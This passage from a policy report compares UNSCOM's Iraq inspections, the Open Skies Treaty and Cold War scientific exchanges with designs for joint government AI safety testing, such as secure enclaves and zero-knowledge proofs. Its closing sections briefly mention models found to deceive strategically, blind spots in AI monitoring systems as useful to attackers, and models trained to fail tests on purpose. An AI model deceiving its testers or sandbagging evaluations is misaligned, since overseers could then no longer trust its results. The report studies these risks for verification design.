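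In an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, Ritter said it was acceptable for CIA employees to join an inspection as long as they worked only for Ekéus. His own example shows how hard this was to guarantee. In June 1996, nine covert CIA operatives were on a team inspecting sites of the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was then supporting a coup plot that relied on units of that force. Ritter had no direct evidence that the nine did anything except help with the inspection, but Iraqi agents had penetrated the plot, and one Iraqi told him that the inspectors were being used to support the coup. Vest and Madsen (1999) allege that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

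### Listening to Saddam's bodyguards

The Iraqi security forces that hid banned weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn about his protection.

In 1996, Ekéus approved a plan to intercept Iraqi communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The inspectors recorded warnings that they were coming and orders to hide material. The translations came too late to help during those inspections, but they taught UNSCOM how Iraq hid material. Ekéus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking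 Saddam.

In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic receivers that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). It let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israeli analysts had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only parts of them. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, and UNSCOM had no independent way to check. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and see the raw material.

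The reason for the takeover is disputed. American officials said Ekéus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control. Both accounts may be right, since automatic receivers were safer for the inspectors and also gave the Americans control.

American intelligence also ran an operation that UNSCOM had never approved. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons facilities, and in 1996 American technicians installed radio relays so that its staff could watch the pictures in Baghdad. According to a *Washington Post* report that Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians hid extra antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, though these messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mission.

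### The story comes out

On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam's security forces. *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan* (Duodu, 1999) quotes the *Post* as saying that Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had what he considered "convincing evidence" of this. Annan's spokesman objected to "so-called confidants" describing Annan's state of mind, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Butler denied that the inspectors were spies, saying "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

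American officials first described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspections, as Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report. They then confirmed the radio interception, which they said UNSCOM had requested. The hidden antennas came to light on 2 March. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but wouldn't comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

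Ekéus denied knowing about the antennas. He told PBS that ordering such an operation showed "a fatal lack of judgment". In 2000 he said that any undercover work, if it had happened, was "stupid beyond belief" and was mostly done under Butler. That timing fits the American takeover of the radio interception but not the antennas, which the *Post* dated to 1996, when Ekéus was still in charge.

Ritter said he had once noticed suspicious activity in Iraq that he took to be American intelligence work done without Ekéus's approval. He wouldn't say whether it involved the antennas. He raised it with Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into it. Ritter then gave Duelfer a memorandum but didn't tell Ekéus. "I'm American, above all else," he explained. Ritter isn't a neutral witness, since he had resigned in anger in August 1998 and the FBI had investigated him over his dealings with Israel. But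 this story doesn't flatter him, which makes it more believable. Even an inspector who had fought hard for UNSCOM's independence put his own country first when the two conflicted.

### Did inspections guide the bombs?

American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Ritter believed they had used his team's findings. Bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of a commander and of Saddam's bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit, and he said nobody outside Iraq had known about the place until his inspectors found it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the January newspaper reports also cited sources in Annan's office as saying the intelligence had helped with targeting.

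Butler strongly doubted it, because the Pentagon had so many other sources. American officials told the *Post* that the intelligence they kept had been of little value in their campaign against the Iraqi government, though they had an obvious reason to play down its value. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Ritter inferred the link from where the bombs fell, and Butler was also guessing. Still, Iraqi leaders had good reason to fear such a link. Inspectors had been inside sensitive sites, and the United States, which wanted to overthrow the government, had access to some of what they learned.

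### What UNSCOM achieved and what it cost

UNSCOM was very good at finding weapons. By Ekéus's estimate, Iraq had declared only a quarter of its real missile capability, and inspectors discovered the rest. Iraq denied for years that it had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors found nothing in samples they took near the Al-Hakam plant in 1991, but they detected traces of anthrax when they later retested the samples with new DNA methods. UNSCOM blew up the plant in 1996. According to Frontline, UNSCOM destroyed more of Iraq's weapons than the Gulf War had. A UN panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, though it still saw important gaps, especially in biology.

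The disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, but they didn't end the inspections. Iraq had stopped those in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, months before the newspaper stories. David Kay, a former inspector, blamed Iraq's behaviour for undermining UNSCOM, although he also thought Ritter's revelations had effectively ended it. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and Annan, Butler and Ekéus all worried that the spying charges would hamper verification of future arms agreements.

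Coe and Vaynman think the harm was far greater. They argue that Iraq blocked inspectors mainly to protect Saddam. Most of the obstruction happened at his palaces and at sites of the Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment and his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 they went to war over weapons Iraq no longer had. Without the trade-off, Coe and Vaynman say, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened.

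There is good evidence that Saddam feared for his safety, but it's less clear that this alone ruled out a deal. Iraq also needed to believe that it would get something in return. According to Ritter, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed. If so, Iraq would have had little reason to cooperate even with safer inspections. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, offers a different explanation, in which Iraqi leaders had cheated and then struggled over how much to reveal.

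The Amorim panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan, and monitor only to carry out Security Council resolutions. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which made its inspectors UN employees and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return. UNMOVIC kept the right to search for hidden weapons. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before leaving ahead of the March 2003 invasion, too short a time to show whether the new rules would have lasted.

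### Rivals in the same aircraft

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory, and had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019. A host could ask to change a route for safety reasons, but couldn't close an area for national security.

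Members limited how much detail the aircraft could record, rather than hiding secret places. The resolution limit was 30 centimetres for ordinary and video cameras, 50 centimetres for heat sensors and 3 metres for radar. Negotiators later defined the camera limit in a way that equals about 60 centimetres by the traditional measure, according to UNIDIR's *Open Skies*. An analyst could still tell a tank from a truck, but couldn't make out sensitive details of electronic equipment.

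The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* explains that each aircraft and its sensors had to be certified before use. The host could inspect them again on arrival. On the way to and from the observation area, the sensors had covers that crews could remove only from outside the aircraft. The treaty also banned crews from transmitting images during the flight. At least a day passed before the observing country received them, so it couldn't use them to aim an immediate attack.

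The Soviet military still feared that visitors would hide forbidden sensors on board. The negotiators therefore let the host insist on supplying the aircraft, an arrangement they called the taxi option. The United States and others accepted this on condition that the host's aircraft carried every permitted sensor at the full resolution the treaty allowed, so that a host couldn't use poor equipment to limit what its visitors saw.

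Members had to accept flights up to an annual quota, which was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. The observer gave at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and showed the host the route at least 24 hours before the flight. This gave the host time to hide movable equipment, but not a factory or an airfield. The observer and the host both received the images, and any other member could buy a copy.

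### Why the United States and Russia left

American complaints were partly about access. Russia restricted flights over Moscow and Kaliningrad and along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting the length of flights over Hawaii and denying Russian crews the use of two air bases.

Some American military and intelligence officials also worried that Russia's switch from film to digital cameras might produce images good enough to make up for weaknesses in its satellites. In 2018 the United States blocked approval of the new cameras, which delayed that year's flights, but it relented before the year ended. When the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from the treaty in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help it target critical infrastructure. The withdrawal took effect that November.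 Russia demanded that the remaining members not share their images with the United States, and left the treaty in December 2021.

Defenders of the treaty replied that satellites already provided more detail. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) gives the resolution of commercial satellite images as 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. The United States also flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. The main benefit went to countries without satellites of their own. Woolf (2019) quotes the American negotiator John Hawes, who called the United States a "major indirect beneficiary" of those countries' greater knowledge and security.

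An analysis prepared for Russia's parliament before it ratified the Open Skies Treaty in 2001 estimated that the flights would add 6–7% to Russia's total information, and called this partial compensation for Western superiority. The analysis was written to inform the ratification vote, so the estimate may be generous. Even if accurate, it suggests a modest gain that the treaty's members had knowingly agreed to allow. This leakage was nothing like the secret operation in Iraq.

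### What separates the two cases

Open Skies observers worked openly for their own governments, so the negotiators planned for them to take home everything they saw. UNSCOM's inspectors were supposed to serve only the UN, but many had careers to return to in the governments that lent them. UNMOVIC's employment rules dealt with part of that problem but couldn't guarantee loyalty. A joint AI test between two governments would probably look more like an Open Skies flight, with each team working for its own side.

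The handling of data differed even more. An Open Skies host knew exactly what its visitors had photographed, because it got the same images. Iraq never saw what the Americans collected, and after March 1998 UNSCOM didn't see all of it either. When records are shared, a rival can still learn things, but the inspected side can work out what the rival has learned, which keeps suspicion from growing beyond that.

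Politics accounts for some of the difference. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections by countries that wanted its leader gone, whereas Open Skies members had volunteered and could fly over each other. The flights also had the easier task of building general confidence. They didn't have to find hidden weapons like the anthrax at Al-Hakam, which aerial photographs would never have uncovered.

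But the rules on equipment mattered too. Open Skies members agreed on the sensors in advance, tested them and could inspect the aircraft before it took off. If a host still suspected a hidden device, it could supply its own plane. UNSCOM, by contrast, accepted radio relays from a government that had its own reasons to eavesdrop, and UNSCOM's chairman says he never knew about the antennas inside them.

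## How Cold War scientific exchanges transferred technology

Scientists who work in a rival's laboratory may learn how to make its technology. Open Skies photographs of a tank factory, by contrast, wouldn't teach anyone to make tanks. The United States admitted thousands of Soviet researchers during the Cold War, and its officials argued for years about which contacts gave away capabilities and which only information.

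The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) lists four things a foreign government might get from researchers: scientific theory, news of who is making progress on what, technology built into equipment, and know-how. Theory and news spread through papers and conversation, and equipment is shipped. Know-how is the practical skill of running an experiment or a process. Little of it gets into papers, and people learn it by working alongside someone who has it. For example, a paper might give the temperature for growing a silicon crystal, but an experienced technician can see when a crystal is starting to go wrong. American intelligence agencies worried about this kind of learning in particular, because long exchanges let visitors take part in research.

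### Who travelled and what they studied

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first general exchange agreement in January 1958. It covered students, scientists, performers, and delegations from industry and farming, and the two governments renewed it every few years. At the Moscow summit of May 1972 they also agreed to cooperate on science and technology, space, health and the environment, and by 1974 they had eleven such agreements. Projects ranged from chemical catalysis to the use of computers in management.

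By the early 1980s, several thousand Soviet visitors a year were entering the United States under some kind of exchange, according to *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982). On the long academic exchanges, Americans mostly went to study Russian history, language and literature, while the Soviet Union mostly sent scientists and engineers. Critics thought this was a bad deal for the United States, and the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* called for a bipartisan committee to assess the risks of every new scientific exchange.

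The CIA shared the concern. Its April 1982 report on Soviet acquisitions, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), lists semiconductors, lasers, nuclear physics and artificial intelligence among the fields that interested Soviet and East European visitors. According to the report, the Soviet side proposed about 50 research programmes each year for an exchange of graduate students and young faculty run by the International Research and Exchanges Board. American reviewers found more than a third of these proposals completely unacceptable because of the technology they might give away.

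Deutch and five colleagues, who had top-level security clearances, agreed that more scientific information flowed east than west, but they thought this was to be expected because American science was ahead in most fields. The imbalance was greatest among junior visitors, while exchanges between senior scientists were much more even. American participants also brought back significant information about Soviet military technology.

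### Bucy's case for guarding know-how

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set out a theory of how technology moves between countries. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, chaired it. Its four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products or applied research.

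The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) describes know-how as "the detail of how to do things". A purchased jet engine can power one aircraft, but a country that learns to design and make jet engines can build thousands and improve on them, and the seller can't take that knowledge back. The critical know-how differs between industries. For jet engines it was design and development, because much of the basic science was already public, while chip makers depended mostly on manufacturing skill.

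The task force thought such details passed between organisations mainly when the owner set out to teach them. In what it called an active relationship, the receiver asks for specific information, tries it out and comes back with better questions, usually over several years. The receiver also needs a clear goal, competent people, and its own suppliers and equipment. The task force believed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these in the industries it studied.

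It then ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from the most effective to the least.

| Place in the ranking | Ways of transferring technology, in order |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Complete factories delivered ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with ongoing contact; training in high technology |
| 6–9 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how |
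| 10–12 | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The ranking is based on expert judgements that the task force itself called "obviously arbitrary". The task force was reassured by how closely its four subcommittees agreed, but their members had similar backgrounds, and most were executives at companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel. Those companies sold finished products, and the report recommended freeing most such products from export controls. The ranking may still be right, but this is a reason to check it against outside evidence.

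The ranking also left out scientific exchanges between governments. "Technical exchange with ongoing contact" got the top rating in all four industries, but the task force was considering arrangements between companies. It thought government exchanges could clearly transfer technology too and advised officials to watch them. But it didn't study any, so using the ranking to judge a scientific exchange goes beyond what the task force assessed.

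### A short list that grew to 700 pages

Bucy's task force wanted officials to stop spending equal effort on every export application, approve most products with little scrutiny, and concentrate on a few critical technologies, especially those in which the United States had made a major advance that its rivals had not. If a rival was already developing a technology in the same way, controls could only delay it, and the delay might have little value.

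Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies. The Pentagon had to give priority to the three categories the task force had recommended: collections of design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment that completes a production line, and products sold with detailed instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

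By 1982 the list had grown to about 700 pages, according to the National Academies, and ranged from specific hardware to whole classes of technology. Part of it was classified, so some people who had to obey it couldn't read it. The Academies' panel found it useless as a guide to scientific communication and asked for drastic cuts. The focus on know-how lasted, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes a later control list for civilian goods with military uses, which includes data and know-how as well as equipment and software.

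### How much leaked through science

The Academies' panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, tried to find out how much of the technology obtained by the Soviet Union had come through open science. Its members received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence. The best available estimate came from Admiral Bobby Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, who told the Senate in May 1982 that Soviet and East European intelligence services had acquired about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union had obtained. He said most of the rest had come from legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" through scientists and students.

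The panel asked every American intelligence agency for evidence that information from universities had damaged national security, and none gave it a specific case. It did hear about visitors who had strayed from their agreed subject or evaded travel limits, and one or two who had done something plainly illegal, such as making intelligence "drops". Deutch and colleagues noticed that some intelligence officers were also alarmed by visitors who spent too long in the library, which was weaker grounds for suspicion because most American researchers would meet the same standard.

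Corson told a reporter that there was "simply no evidence" of a large outflow from universities, according to *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*. That was true, but nobody had been in a good position to find any. To prove a leak, analysts would have to trace a piece of information from an American laboratory to Moscow and then into a particular weapon, and they would have to do this many times before they could compare one channel with another. The government committee responsible for this work had taken it on only in late 1981. Inman's 70% is also hard to interpret, because neither the panel nor its subpanel explains how to weigh a radar blueprint against a crate of machine tools.

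Government screening may have kept the leakage low. An interagency committee had advised on visits from communist countries since the mid-1950s. It formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and judged a third of those, or just over 2% of the total, to be significant problems. It usually suggested changes rather than a refusal. The CIA's figure for the young researchers' exchange is much higher, but it covers one programme with long stays and technical subjects. It also counts what Soviet officials asked for rather than what they got.

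The CIA's most worrying example was a Soviet scientist who managed to get assigned to research on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The agency wrote that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons. Officials feared exactly this kind of apprenticeship, and the CIA's guess is plausible, but the agency gave no evidence of what he did next.

### What the Soviet records showed

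The Office of the Secretary of Defense published better figures three years later in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report doesn't name the agency that wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence told the recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar, apparently hinting that the CIA had written it.

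The report draws on internal Soviet data about a programme run by the Military Industrial Commission, which was in charge of weapons development. Weapons designers asked the commission for foreign documents and equipment, and it assigned the requests to collectors. The KGB and military intelligence did most of the collecting. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees also took part, mainly through open contacts at conferences, universities and businesses.

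These open and academic collectors satisfied about 20% of the requests that the programme fully met in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but supplied only about 5% of the material that Soviet officials considered most significant. The programme fully met more than 3,500 requests from 1976 to 1980, and officials rated 5–10% of them most significant. On those figures, the academic collectors' worldwide share would be roughly 9 to 18 of the most significant finds over those five years.

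The 5% may understate the share from exchanges, because KGB officers also travelled in academic delegations and their finds would count as the KGB's. It may also overstate that share, because the collectors it covers also went to business meetings and gathered published material. The estimates of benefit came from Soviet managers, who tended to exaggerate the savings from acquisitions, although the American analysts considered the totals conservative.

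Conferences helped the Soviets more than Bucy's ranking might suggest. Soviet officials credited a handful of them, including one on radar and another on optical devices, with saving about 100 person-years of research. But the evidence about visiting scientists was weak. American universities that interested the military more tended to have more Soviet-bloc visitors, but the analysts had little data showing that particular visitors had orders to collect anything.

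The records fit the top of Bucy's ranking quite well. The CIA had already described how the Soviet Union built its Kama truck plant with more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment and technology, then used the trucks in Afghanistan. The records fit the bottom of the ranking less well. Bucy's task force thought that engineers could rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart. But in the late 1970s Soviet collectors obtained about 700 embargoed products a year for copying and other uses, and most requests for "technology" seem to have been for hardware alone. Soviet engineers closely copied Intel's 8080A processor and kept part of its number.

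The American analysts concluded that protecting products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them. Soviet buyers had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, which the analysts estimated had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. Bucy had wanted tight controls on much of this equipment, so he was only partly wrong. Copying also left the Soviet Union dependent on the next Western chip, and the analysts expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex.

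### Reagan leaves basic research open

Scientists and officials had been arguing about restraints on unclassified research since the Bucy report, according to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. President Ronald Reagan largely settled the dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) applies to federally funded research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and states that the products of such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and decide whether to do so before awarding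 funding. The directive cites Corson's finding that universities and open science had contributed little to the leakage, but warns that the problem could grow as universities worked more closely with industry.

The directive was closer to Bucy's view than the long argument might suggest, because it excludes industrial development, design and production from fundamental research, and Bucy had most wanted to protect those activities. It also allows restrictions under existing statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that restrictions increased after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the Pentagon had to remind its agencies of the policy in 2008.

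### How far the ranking fits AI

Sharing a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is rather like selling a product without its manual, because the recipient can use it but doesn't learn how its makers chose the questions or threw out the bad ones. This would fall near the bottom of Bucy's ranking. But his task force also advised officials to judge a product by what it lets the buyer do. By that rule, a government might reasonably withhold a good test of virus design even if the recipient would learn nothing from it about how to write another.

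Publishing a paper would also rank near the bottom, next to commercial literature. The task force thought that such material helped a rival mainly by showing which approaches were worth pursuing. AI papers still do this, but they can transfer more than a brochure about jet engines. If the method is an instruction to the model, or the paper comes with working code, a competent reader can use it the same day without building a factory. Information and know-how are therefore much harder to separate in AI than they were in the technologies of 1976.

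The ranking applies best to seconded staff who build tests together. They ask questions, try things out and return with better questions, as Bucy described. The American, British and Singaporean testers worked this way on their mismatched maths scores in 2024. A year's secondment would probably teach far more than a week's visit. But the visitors would mainly learn how to test models, including elicitation methods, and wouldn't learn how to train a leading model unless its developers joined in.

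Stolen model weights don't fit the ranking because they are a finished product that a thief with enough computing power could use without any teaching. But as with the copied Intel chip, the thief would still have to work out how to make the next model.

Corson's finding is therefore more reassuring about open research than about the private methods that a joint test might use. His panel proposed that universities face restrictions only on technology that met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly; have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses; offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon; and be unavailable from any country with weaker controls. Most published AI tests would fail the last condition, since anyone can download them. An unpublished method for getting a model to break into computer networks could meet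 all four.

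## Ways to test together while revealing less

Governments can test AI models together without showing each other everything, though each way of doing so still requires someone to trust someone else. They can test separately and exchange only conclusions, choose harmless subjects, put an interface between the testers and the model, run the test inside a sealed computer, or rely on mathematical proofs.

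| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the partners have to trust | Trials on real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tests | Each side's own models and questions | Conclusions | The other side's testers, to be competent and honest | Many separate tests, but no announced exchange between Washington and Beijing |
| Harmless subjects | Shared questions on bias or language, for example | Full results | Hardly anyone | Several exercises among friendly governments |
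| Interface | The testers' questions | The model's answers | The owner, not to keep the questions; the testers, not to copy the model | Routine, including on unreleased models |
| Secure enclave | An encrypted model and encrypted questions | Whatever both sides agreed to release | The chip maker, and whoever houses the machine | One small commercial model, in 2026 |
| Cryptographic proof | A model that stays with its owner | A proof that a stated result is correct | Nobody, as far as the calculation goes | Still far slower than running the model |

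### Testing apart

Parallel testing is the easiest to arrange because no outsider gets access to the model or sees the test questions. Something similar already happens without any agreement. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a republished *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that leading American developers had reached similar conclusions.

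Each government has to take the other's conclusions on trust, and even an honest report may be wrong if the testers were bad at drawing out a model's capabilities. The two governments could check their testers' skill by first testing the same public model, each with its own private methods, and comparing scores. A large gap would show that one team was missing something, without revealing either team's methods. This comparison wouldn't catch a team that held back on purpose.

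The essay recommends that the two countries discuss how to run safety tests without sharing the tests' content. In one example, a laboratory study measures whether an AI model helps people make dangerous compounds faster than the published literature would. American and Chinese experts could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments without revealing how they get a model to help. They could also discuss content filters and usage limits, which work from outside the model, but not safeguards that depend on its inner workings. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management or incident reporting.

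The partners could also test only harmless subjects such as bias, though they would learn very little about whether a model could attack a power grid. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing the systems that monitor and control AI models, since this doesn't seem to carry the same risks as testing the models directly. That seems optimistic if a company really uses the monitoring system, because a list of its blind spots would be valuable to an attacker.

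### Questions through an interface

Testing a model through an interface protects its weights but lets its owner see the testers' questions. Contracts and promises to keep no logs help, but the testers can't check that the owner has honored them, and questions may also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half.

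The testers also can't tell whether the model they are testing is the one the company will release. They could avoid both problems by running the model themselves, but owners rarely share the weights, which are very expensive to produce. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an owner gave an outside tester a leading model's weights solely to keep the test questions secret.

### How a sealed computer works

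A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Two parties who don't trust each other can both put secrets into the enclave, provided they know what it will do with them.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates confirming that the key is genuine. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints. Each party builds the same software from public source code and compares its fingerprints with the signed list. If they match, the owner sends the encrypted model to the enclave and the tester sends the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

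Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, since it can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the rest. Software in the enclave would then check that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

The idea has moved quite quickly from toy examples to a commercial product. In 2024 Anthropic and the British AI safety institute tried it with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology data as stand-ins for real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took about 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions, according to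 *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a way to catch a swapped model. The enclave signs and publishes a record that links the score to fingerprints of the model and the test, so users can later check that the model answering them is the one that earned the score. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the slowdown and extra cost came from using an enclave without a graphics chip.

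By 2026 that problem had largely gone away for small models. On 27 August Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single Nvidia graphics chip with enclave protection. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%. AVERI, an American research institute, tested the model with unreleased questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

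This trial was much better than the one in 2024, because both sides put in real secrets. Trask and colleagues admit that it also had gaps. Rewriting Google's proprietary code to fit the agreed list would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside could fully check. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, because building it requires private keys. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI and Singapore accepted that arrangement, but it's hard to imagine a Chinese ministry doing so.

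The secrecy also means that a model's owner can't notice a tester who is collecting answers for distillation. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers to grade them, while Google saw nothing. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the number and length of answers beforehand.

Some tests need more than a model's answers. Tinfoil (2026), which provides enclave services, describes a design with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor record or adjust a model's internal activity inside an enclave, while controls limit what information leaves it. Those controls would have to be very good if the testers came from a rival, because internal activity reveals more about a model than its answers do.

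### Whose chip and whose building

An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud company don't work together against them. A business can reasonably assume they won't. But in an American-Chinese test, both companies might well be American, and Chinese officials would worry that Washington could order them to cooperate. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

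The two sides could run the test twice, once on each country's chips. Schnabl and colleagues point out that each side could then believe the result from the chip it trusts, but both chips would hold both sides' secrets, and one faulty enclave would be enough to leak them. So rivals may find it easier to agree that a score is genuine than to keep the model and questions secret.

Secure enclaves may also be vulnerable to whoever has physical access to them. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers of cloud enclaves have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. That choice makes sense when the machine is in a guarded data centre and the attacker is a remote criminal, but a government that hosts the machine can open it up. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) also cites two attacks, CipherSteal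 and HyperTheft, in which researchers extracted inputs and model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can undo the protection too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust data that the enclave's fingerprints don't cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists enclave protection for AI as something to implement, and stresses that it must cover the whole path from the encrypted question to the encrypted answer. Leading models are harder to protect because they need many chips at once, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

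Rivals might be better served by a small group of computers in a building that both sides guard. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call these trusted clusters in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and list building them among the work still to do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of moving the secure component from the AI chip to a separate device, so the partners would not have to rely on an enclave inside the chip.

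### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, can avoid the hardware problem. For an AI test, the owner first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits the owner to that model without disclosing the weights. The owner then runs the model on the tester's questions and produces a proof that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint. The tester can check the proof on any computer, and an answer the model didn't give would have almost no chance of passing.

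Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. It also hides the model but normally not the test questions, because the owner has to run the model on them to make the proof. Other kinds of encryption can hide the questions, but they also require heavy computation. A proof verifies only that the calculation was correct, so it would not detect that the owner had trained the model to fail tests on purpose.

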